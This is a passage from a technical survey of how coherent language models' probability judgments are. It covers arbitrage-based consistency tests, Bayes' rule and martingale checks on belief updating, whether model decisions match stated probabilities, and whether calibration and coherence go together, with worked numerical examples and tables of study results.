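- In a **dispersed** set, each joint event belonged to a different range of A. Each one only had to be no more probable than its own range.

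The mean profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison across two days, it was 0.0021 higher, about as much as the entire profit in the basic test.

The model answered each question separately, with no information about how the researchers would group them. The higher profit on linked sets therefore comes from inconsistencies that were already in its answers and that looser sets leave hidden, not from linked questions making the answers worse. Users will likewise run into the inconsistency if they add up joint probabilities, but not if they read them one at a time.

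Andrews and Sarkar also found that the model's answers about a single share became less coherent when the prompt contained the histories of two shares, even though the 14 questions about that share had not changed.

### Asking in a different way

All of the experiments on how to ask questions used GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers chose partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. They found that an irrelevant remark could raise its profit about tenfold, but the profit started so low that this increase only brought it to about 0.02.

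**Repeating the question.** Averaging up to five answers barely helped, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Repetition can help more when a system's answers vary. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster in which GPT-5.1 reads news articles before answering. The sums of its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.047 for complementary pairs and 0.224 for longer lists of exclusive outcomes, which corresponds to typical misses of about 0.22 and 0.47. Averaging ten runs cut the violations of these sum rules by about 42%. This partial reduction fits Potash's distinction, in which averaging removes noise but not persistent disagreement.

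Most of the seven irrelevant remarks that Andrews and Sarkar inserted made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The two with the largest effects were that the requester felt optimistic about the share and that they had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%. Remarks about having had coffee that morning and about a phone battery at 70% also reduced coherence. An anchor such as 70% can break coherence by pulling all answers towards the same number. If a model would have given 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its complement, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which sum to 1.04 instead of 1.

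Showing the model how often past returns had landed in each range improved coherence. Telling it to count those frequencies itself and then adjust them using its judgment made coherence much worse, perhaps because the model adjusted them differently in each session. Adding the company's name raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A headline is a good reason to change a forecast, but the changed forecasts should still be consistent with each other.

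**Asking several questions at once.** Coherence improved when the model gave probabilities for an event and its complement in one reply. It worsened when the reply covered two events that merely overlapped or were mutually exclusive. When one request covered all 14 events, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce.

The GPT-5 study in the previous section did not establish whether answering related questions in one conversation makes a model more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was much more coherent when it answered them in one request. It can produce a coherent set of forecasts when it sees all the questions together, but the forecasts it gives in separate sessions do not form such a set. Most people ask one question at a time, so they get the less coherent answers.

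### What negation tests miss

Potash also checked whether the probabilities of an event and its negation summed to 1, and whether those of the possible causes did. For every model, these sums were typically within 0.02 of 1. Haiku's median error was 0.01, but its direct and rebuilt answers differed by 6.1 points on average. Rescaling its probabilities for the causes to sum to exactly 1 lowered its mean residual from 0.37 to 0.30, so most of the disagreement did not come from errors in that sum.

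In the textile plant example, suppose a model gives 0.45 to closure and 0.55 to no closure. It also gives the correct probabilities for the *Gazette*'s being careful or careless and for closure in each case, and its probability for every negation matches. Each pair sums to one, but the parts imply a 0.307 probability of closure, 14 points below the direct answer. A negation test compares each judgment only with its negation, so it cannot detect this inconsistency.

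Making a forecaster's answers agree on negations can make it break other rules more often. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of real events against ten rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the law of total probability in nearly half of the question sets. Each of these violations was at least as large as answering 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to its negation. The researchers then built a forecaster on GPT-4o mini that asks each question along with its negation, adjusts the two answers to make them consistent, and repeats this up to four times. The table gives the average violation on questions from news articles, measured as guaranteed betting profit. The bets differ from Andrews and Sarkar's, so the two scales are not comparable.

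| Rule | GPT-4o mini | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Law of total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.062 | 0.131 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.084 | 0.136 |

The forecaster became almost perfectly consistent on negations, but its violations of the product rule for two events doubled. This may be because the procedure moves answers towards 50%. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation rule and the law of total probability. It fails the product rule, because it answers 0.5 for "*A* and *B*" when the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

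A decomposition test can also miss errors. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would have a residual of zero on Potash's two-cause items, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Potash can rule this out because the correct answers are known, but someone testing forecasts of open questions cannot. Testing the product rule would expose such a model, and a developer whose software multiplies probabilities needs to test that rule anyway.

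## Tests of how probabilities change with evidence

A model often receives new information while it works, such as a lab result or another document. Calibration on a fixed set of questions does not show whether its probabilities change by the right amount in response. The axioms of probability place two requirements on these changes, and researchers can test both without knowing any outcomes.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

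The probability that a claim *A* is true and evidence *x* appears is P(*x* given *A*) P(*A*). It is also P(*A* given *x*) P(*x*). Setting these equal gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(x)}.$$

The same equation holds for not *A*. Dividing one by the other removes P(*x*):

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(\text{not }A\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

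The odds of a claim after the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a pump being faulty, 0.9 to an alarm sounding if the pump is faulty, and 0.3 to an alarm sounding if it isn't. The prior odds of a fault are 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so an alarm should raise the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. If the model gives 0.35 when a user reports an alarm, its odds are 0.54. It has multiplied the prior odds by 2.15 instead of 3, a change in natural log odds of 0.77 instead of 1.10. The model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, even if 0.9 and 0.3 are also wrong for real pumps.

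The test requires the likelihoods because a probability alone does not determine how much it should change. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) includes a standard example in its derivations. Someone who starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely should give heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* flips. That is 0.5 after 4 heads in 8 flips and also after 49 in 98, so a calibration test puts both probabilities in the same bin. But ten more heads in a row should raise the first to 0.75 and the second only to 0.55.

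### Correlating implied and actual updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models from five families. One item concerns a speaker's favourite author, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers obtained three token probabilities for each author in separate conversations:

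- the **prior**, the probability of "Jane Austen" when the speaker is about to name a favourite author;
- the **likelihood**, the probability of "social observers" when the speaker has already named Austen;
- the **posterior**, the probability of "Jane Austen" when the speaker has already mentioned social observers.

The researchers compared authors in pairs, such as Austen and Shakespeare, so they did not need to list every possible author. GPT-4o wrote the items, which covered ten categories and produced 6,460 comparisons.

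The way base models are built does not guarantee that their probabilities obey Bayes' rule, because the chain rule does not relate the probability of a text that names the author first to the probability of one that gives the evidence first.

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between a model's actual log-odds updates and the updates implied by its likelihoods. The table also gives the gradient (the slope of the line that best predicts actual updates from implied ones) and the share of updates in the right direction. Each cell compares a smaller and a larger model from one family.

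| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.6 | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.0 | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 / 10.3 | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 / 8.0 | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 / 14.8 | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 74% / 76% |

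Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The trend may not extend to today's chatbots, since the largest model had under 15 billion parameters and none had post-training. An earlier comparison had found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that its measure, the size of the error, gave the more confident model a worse score. A useless model that gave every token the same probability would have no error by this measure, because its implied and actual updates would both be zero.

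Correlation has the opposite weakness, because a model that always updates half as much as it should still gets a perfect coefficient of 1. The gradients suggest all the models updated too little. At the larger Llama model's gradient of 0.457, evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 75% would typically raise it to about 62%.

Noise in the likelihoods can also lower the gradient, because some implied updates are large only by chance and the actual updates do not contain that error. If this noise caused all the scatter, the corrected gradient for the larger Llama model would be 0.457 / 0.739², or about 0.84. Noise could therefore account for most of the shortfall. The evidence that models update in the right direction is thus stronger than the evidence that they update too little.

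### Models that reason before answering

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer, post-trained models on a game of Twenty Questions about animals. For each animal on a model's list, they took the model's own probabilities for answers such as "yes, it swims". They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each animal should be after the answers so far, and compared the results with the probabilities the model gave for the animals.

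Without reasoning, all five models were far from the calculated probabilities after only a few questions. Reasoning greatly reduced the gap for the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

In a second task, models identified fictional proteins from experimental results, using probabilities stated in the prompt. When they used reasoning, they calculated the posterior probabilities almost exactly. A harder version required a simulation, and models without tools either made up the simulation's results or used approximations that were too crude. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

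The errors substantially hurt performance when models also chose the next question or experiment. Without reasoning, the average probability they assigned to the right answer ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent.

Agreement with Bayes' rule says less about how well a model updates when the evidence is conclusive. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's and Claude's posteriors largely matched those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in another of its experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio implies a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, so a model can match Bayes' rule in these cases by always answering 100%.

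### The martingale property

A coherent forecaster may expect to change a probability but cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. In the pump example, the probability of an alarm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The probability of a fault becomes 0.429 if the alarm sounds and 0.034 if it does not, and the average is

$$0.42\times0.429+0.58\times0.034=0.20,$$

which is where it started. This is the law of total probability from the previous section, applied to future evidence instead of hidden causes. If the average were 0.25, the model should already say 0.25. Otherwise, someone could buy tickets at 0.20 and expect to sell them back for 0.25.

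A sequence of probabilities is a martingale if each one equals the expected value of every later one. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) was the first paper to test whether in-context learning, in which a model makes predictions from examples in its prompt, has this property. The paper describes a hypothetical drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a model to generate the other results one at a time, with each one added to the prompt. The generated results add no information about the drug, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next patient.

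Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning in several language models is Bayesian, and concluded that it is not. In the simplest experiment, they showed models 50 results of a biased coin and had them generate more. Most models passed over 25 further results, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from Bayesian behavior on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases.

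They also point out that small failures accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. Drift in a long sequence is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks a coherent method than drift in a short one.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) object to treating such tests as pass or fail in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, which an exact Bayesian would not do. The paper measures how much these departures increase log loss. It found that the predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies. After two heads in two flips, for instance, the observed frequency of heads is 1, while the Bayesian prediction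 from the formula above is 0.75.

### Drift on multiple-choice questions

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible, and recorded its probability for each option at every step. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

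A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, because predictable rises in probability after some answers can cancel predictable falls after others.

Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it cannot reach immediately. Their results for the same model cast doubt on this. The table compares the model's ordinary answers with estimates from long sequences.

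| Question set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sequence | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 0.107 | 0.127 |
| ARC (school science) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 0.125 | 0.162 |
| TinyMMLU (exam questions) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 0.246 | 0.176 |

If the settled probabilities were the model's true beliefs, the model would have much less knowledge than its first answers indicate. The unusual request is more likely to have caused the drift. When the researchers began the sequence with five ordinarily sampled answers, the drift shrank and accuracy returned to about its usual level.

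### Calibrated before and after, but incoherent

A model can be calibrated both before and after it sees evidence and still update incoherently. Suppose a company ships half its orders by air and half by sea, and 30% of the air orders and 70% of the sea orders arrive late. From a short summary of each order, a model assigns a 0.3 probability of lateness to air orders and 0.7 to sea orders. After it reads each order's long tracking log, it assigns 0.5 to every order.

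Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, since half of all orders are late. But the probability for an air order rises from 0.3 to 0.5 whatever the log contains, so a bettor can buy a ticket at 0.3 and sell it back at 0.5 for a sure profit. The update also violates Bayes' rule, because it multiplies the odds by 7/3 for every possible log, and evidence cannot support a claim whichever way it turns out. The average over all orders stays at 0.5, so a test that pooled the orders would find no drift. The Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.25, because the answers had become less informative. Requiring joint calibration would also rule out this update, because the orders that get 0.3 and then 0.5 are late only 30% of the time.

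Checking calibration before and after the evidence also does not test the model's likelihoods. In the pump example, the model's fault probabilities of 0.2 before the evidence, 0.43 after an alarm and 0.03 after silence could all match the true frequencies. If the model gave an alarm a probability of 0.6 with a fault and 0.3 without one, its likelihood ratio would be 2, but its update from 0.2 to 0.43 implies a ratio of about 3. A study that asked only about faults would not detect this mismatch.

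Conversely, a miscalibrated model's probabilities can change in a predictable direction even if it updates perfectly. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a line that predicts the change in a model's probability from its starting value. A positive slope, which the study uses as a measure of entrenchment, means that higher starting values tend to rise more or fall less. But suppose a model gives 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time and 0.3 to claims that are true 10% of the time. Conclusive evidence will move its average probability to 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, which produces a positive slope without any error in updating. To separate miscalibration from faulty updating, researchers have to weight the possible evidence by the model's own probabilities, as in the pump calculation.

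### Whether choices fit the stated probabilities

A model's actions can also be inconsistent with the probabilities it gives. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical diagnosis, using GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children, with 200 patients each. A model gave the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation, and in another decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

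A model that diagnoses at a probability of 0.3 may give missed cases much more weight than false alarms. The researchers therefore did not assume how a model weighs different mistakes, and tested two requirements that hold for a wide range of weightings.

One requirement is that a model's stated probability should include all the information about the patient's condition that its decision reflects. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 50 of them, of whom 24 are ill, and rules it out in the other 50, of whom 6 are ill. The 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for both groups, even though the patients the model diagnosed are four times as likely to be ill. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibration did not fix the problem.

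The failures were small for most models. Adding the decision to a statistical prediction of the patient's condition reduced the prediction's squared error by an average of 15% for Llama but 5% to 6% for the others. Rounding or random variation in the stated probabilities could cause part of this reduction, since either would remove information that the decision might still contain.

The other requirement is that decisions shift towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly met it, and Llama clearly violated it on fever. The remaining six showed no clear violation, but their decisions might not have shifted at every step. This requirement matters because a model that picked both its numbers and its decisions at random would pass the other test.

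These tests differ from both coherence and calibration tests. A model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has incoherent probabilities, but its choices may still fit them. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities for the same patients followed the law of total probability, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) examined whether models bet in the direction of their stated probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% to an event but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. By the model's own estimate, the bet has an expected gain of 0.8 units per unit staked (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1). The 2026 study found such mismatches much less often in the most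 capable models. Weaker models' answers to differently framed decisions sometimes seemed to reflect the same underlying quantity, but on inconsistent numerical scales.

It also found that models' probabilities change meaningfully as they reason. The probability a model gives in one conversation may therefore differ from the one it bases a choice on in another, even if each choice fits the reasoning that led to it.

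## Whether calibration and coherence go together in the same model

Neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other, but the two might still tend to occur together in practice. If they do, a developer who tests a model for one also learns something about the other. Matta and colleagues make the strongest claim that the two are unrelated, writing that their results suggest calibration is "orthogonal to probabilistic validity".

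### Seven metrics and three readouts

The claim rests on seven metrics, which Matta, Naphade and Zou call C1 in one version of the work and CoherenceBench in others, such as *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. Two of them are calibration error and AUROC, and two more check that confidence stays the same when the question or the answer is reworded. The remaining three test rules of probability:

- **Normalization:** the probabilities of different answers to one question sum to 1.
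- **Conjunction consistency:** on a question that takes two steps, confidence in the final answer equals confidence in the true first step times confidence in the second step once the model has been told the first.
- **Entailment monotonicity:** confidence on the full question is no higher than confidence on the second step alone, again with the true first step supplied.

In the main experiment, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, answered each question 16 times at temperature 0.5. The researchers used three readouts: the probability the model wrote when asked about its answer, P(True), and the share of the 16 replies that gave the same answer. They measured calibration on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA and tested the two-step rules on a different set, MuSiQue.

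| | Verbalized | P(True) | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average deviation from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

Some of the coherence scores are good for trivial reasons. Probabilities computed as shares of a sample always sum to 1. The verbalized probabilities satisfied the product rule because nearly all of them were close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. They also violated monotonicity on only 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% for the sample shares.

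### How well the results support the claim

No readout in the table is both well calibrated and incoherent. Calibration errors of 0.778 and 0.700 are very large, and 0.251 is still poor. In the first two columns, calibration and normalization fail for the same reason. An average distance of 5.055 means that the scores for different answers to one question added up to about 6 on average. At most one of those answers can be right, so a model that gives each a probability near 1 is both incoherent and badly overconfident.

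In one row of the paper's appendix, the verbalized probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B are both perfectly calibrated and coherent, even though their sums were 1.000 away from 1. The model got no answers right, so its calibration error of 0.000 is possible only if it gave every answer a probability of 0. Those probabilities are coherent because only a sum above 1 would break the axioms. The 16 replies need not include every possible answer, so the missing probability can belong to answers the model never gave.

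In the paper's test, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, lowered both the calibration error of Llama 3 8B (from 0.271 to 0.212) and its deviation from the product rule (from 0.244 to 0.144). This contradicts the abstract, which says that common interventions reduce calibration error but leave structural violations unchanged. Sensitivity to rewording barely changed (from 0.498 to 0.488), but the paper classifies that as a failure of faithfulness, not of structure.

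In one comparison, preference training improved calibration but worsened coherence. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with further preference training had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its deviation from the product rule was 15% larger. Its AUROC also fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. The evidence is weak because the standard errors in the appendix imply that each model answered only 14 to 40 of the two-step questions. The 15% increase is about one standard error of the baseline average, while the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting is nearly three. The appendix also lists the same baseline figures under Llama 3.3 70B, so the two models may differ in more than preference training.

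The appendix allows a more direct check across models. Calibration error and sensitivity to rewording have a rank correlation of 0.26, computed here from the sampled shares of eight models. For the five models with results on two-step questions, calibration error has a rank correlation of 0.6 with deviation from the product rule and −0.5 with the rate of monotonicity violations. With so few models, these figures are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

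*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence methods with good calibration or discrimination often gave different scores when the prompt was reworded, or failed to change their scores when the answer's meaning changed. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to rewording or sensitivity to meaning, but it could still be positively correlated with them.

### A coherent forecaster that fails the two-step tests

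Another problem with the 31% figure is that a perfectly coherent forecaster can violate the monotonicity metric. Suppose the question is who was mayor of a novelist's home town in 1950. A forecaster is 90% sure that the town was Ashby, and knows who was mayor there, but gives 10% to the true town, Barton. When told that the town was Barton, it gives 40% to its best guess about the mayor and 30% to each of two others.

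This forecaster gives Ashby's mayor a probability of 0.9 on the full question, and gives the three candidates from Barton 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. All its probabilities come from one distribution, so nobody could make a Dutch book against it. Yet the monotonicity metric counts a violation, because 0.9 is more than 0.4. The conjunction metric compares 0.9 with 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and gives a deviation of 0.86.

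Both metrics use the forecaster's confidence in its most probable answer to each question, and here those answers concern different towns. The probability axioms require only that "the town was Barton and its mayor was Smith" be no more probable than "Barton's mayor was Smith". If Smith is the best guess for Barton's mayor, those probabilities are 0.04 and 0.4, which meets the requirement.

The paper's appendix defends the metric on the grounds that, "by construction of the dataset", the model's answer to the second step is right whenever its answer to the full question is right. But the data set guarantees only that the two questions have the same correct answer in the actual world, where the town was Barton. The forecaster's 0.9 is for the possibility that the town was Ashby. If the town was Ashby, the answer to the full question is right, but the guess about Barton's mayor still has only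 a 40% chance of being right.

The conjunction metric can fail even when the forecaster has no false belief. Someone who gives 50% each to France and Germany as a chemist's birthplace can be certain that the chemist was born in Europe. Under the metric, confidence in Europe should be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but it is 1. Another part of the appendix describes the monotonicity comparison as between the full question and the *first* step. Under that description, confidence of 1 in Europe and 0.5 in France would also count as a monotonicity violation.

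Sampling also introduces errors. Each confidence comes from 16 replies, and any drop in confidence, however small, counts as a violation. If the underlying shares were 0.7 for the full question and 0.8 for the second step, which is coherent, chance would reverse their order about a fifth of the time. The temperature of 0.5 also exaggerates the lead of the most common answer, and does so more when the other answers are many and individually unlikely. For example, if answers are single tokens, the top answer to the full question might have a probability of 0.50, with five others at 0.10 each, while the top answer to the second step has 0.55, with one other at 0.45. At a temperature of 0.5, the top answers' shares become 0.83 and 0.60, which turns a coherent pair into a violation.

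The 31% figure does show that the model's replies often agreed with each other more on the full question than on the second step with the first supplied. This matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right, since replies can agree because they share a wrong first step. The figure doesn't measure how often the model's probabilities break the axioms, which could be more or less than 31%. A valid test of that would ask about the same chain of claims both times, as in the Smith example.

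### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

The evidence that incoherence and error go together comes mainly from forecasting. Paleka and colleagues examined whether forecasters that break more rules of probability also make worse predictions. They tested 15 forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. Seven answered directly and eight reasoned first.

They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined these questions into related sets, such as a question and its negation, and a further check rejected sets whose questions weren't related as intended. The forecasters answered each question separately. For each of ten rules, every forecaster answered 500 sets except o1-preview,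 which answered 50 because of its cost.

The researchers measured violations in two ways. The betting measure is the profit that a trader can guarantee against a market maker whose prices move with each trade. For a claim with probability *a* and its negation with probability *b*, it is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

The pair 0.7 and 0.6 gives 0.095. The pair 0.5 and 0.6, which misses a sum of 1 by 0.1, gives 0.010. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses by the same amount but gives 0.057, because the measure penalizes misses near 0 and 1 more heavily. The sampling measure instead compares each miss with the random error of a forecaster who estimates every probability from a limited number of simulations.

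The table gives the correlation between each violation and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Rule | Platforms, betting | Platforms, sampling | News, betting | News, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrases get equal probability | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| *A* is no more probable than what it implies | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
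| P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* or *B*) + P(*A* and *B*) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(*A* and *B*) is within the limits set by P(*A*) and P(*B*) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| P(*A* or *B*) is within the limits set by P(*A*) and P(*B*) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* but not *A*) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
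| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The two product rules were the most reliable guides to accuracy. The negation rule, which is the easiest to test, was a decent guide on one set of questions but useless on the other. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have made a correlation too easy to show. That left at most 14 forecasters. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 to be statistically significant, but these were not fully independent, since many were pairs of the same model with and without reasoning.

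Stronger models may simply do better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues point out. For comparison, they report that the models' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly, but a large part of that relationship could still reflect general ability.

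One procedure for making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent did not reliably improve accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem about coherent rivals, which concerns the total score over all the related questions. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. Changing these to 0.555 and 0.445 lowers the total squared error but raises the squared error on the claim itself from 0.09 to about 0.20.

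Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship in their questions about share prices, where arbitrage profit and Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, and the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216 while the profits varied about a hundredfold. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different Brier scores. Several models were also trained on data from after the test dates, which could have affected their accuracy.

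### Why accuracy is not calibration

These correlations involve the Brier score, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration. If $a(p)$ is the share of claims given probability *p* that are true, the average Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-a(p))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(p)(1-a(p))\bigr].$$

The first part of the Brier score is a squared calibration error. The second is the error that would remain after perfect recalibration, and it is large when a model gives the same probability to true and false claims. In the imaginary examples near the start, Model B's score of 0.24 comes entirely from the second part, and Model C's 0.16 comes entirely from the first. Incoherence could therefore correlate strongly with the Brier score even if it were unrelated to calibration, because incoherent models separate true claims from false ones poorly.

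Calibration and coherence can move in opposite directions. Joy combined the small model Laya's probabilities for categories and finer labels on MASSIVE, instead of using its direct choices. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 33.0% and the Brier score, summed over all labels, improved from 0.884 to 0.841, but calibration error rose from 0.046 to 0.124.

Part of the correlation with the Brier score is also mechanical, because incoherence adds at least the squared distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, whatever the outcome. The least coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's test had a mean profit of 0.199. To make 14 answers with that profit coherent, at least one must change by 0.199, and none has to change by more. The squared distance, averaged over the answers, is therefore between 0.199²/14 (about 0.003) and 0.199² (about 0.040). The Brier scores of all 15 models differ by only 0.019,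 so incoherence alone could account for much of the gap between the least coherent models and the rest. It can't explain differences among the most coherent models, because the same calculation gives at most 0.000004 for a profit of 0.002.

### Errors within one model

Comparing answers from a single model removes differences in general ability between models. Potash's *Latent Coherence* did this using questions with known correct probabilities. It tested whether a model's direct answer was further from the truth when it disagreed more with the answer rebuilt from its parts. The table covers 130 decompositions per model, with errors and residuals in log-odds.

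| Model | Rank correlation of residual and error | Mean error, residual up to 0.1 | Mean error, residual above 0.5 (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
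| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

A large residual is a useful warning of larger errors in every model, though the top two models have too few cases to estimate how much larger. A small residual is less reassuring, because the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

Potash notes that some of this relationship is unavoidable. If two answers to the same question differ by 0.6, at least one of them must be off by 0.3 or more. If the errors in the direct and rebuilt answers were independent and followed the same normal distribution, this effect alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. The observed values of 0.40 to 0.62 are somewhat higher, perhaps because some questions are hard enough to make both answers inaccurate. If the two answers tended to err in the same direction, the effect would produce a correlation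 below 0.37, and more of the observed relationship would need another explanation.

The residual doesn't indicate which answer to trust. Where it exceeded 0.5, Gemini's rebuilt answers were more accurate on average than its direct ones (errors of 1.25 versus 1.68), but the direct answers were more accurate for Haiku (0.89 versus 1.41) and DeepSeek (0.75 versus 1.09).

Distance from the correct probability also differs from calibration error, since a constant forecast can be calibrated even when nearly every answer differs somewhat from the correct probability. These results support using incoherence to find unreliable answers, but they leave open whether incoherent models are also badly calibrated.

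### Both properties in the same answers

Joy measured calibration error and incoherence on the same examples. The figures for Laya show how much the result depends on which answers the researcher tests for calibration.

| Laya | TREC | CLINC150 | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between categories and finer labels | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error, finer labels | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
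| Calibration error, broad categories | 0.033 | 0.105 | 0.258 |

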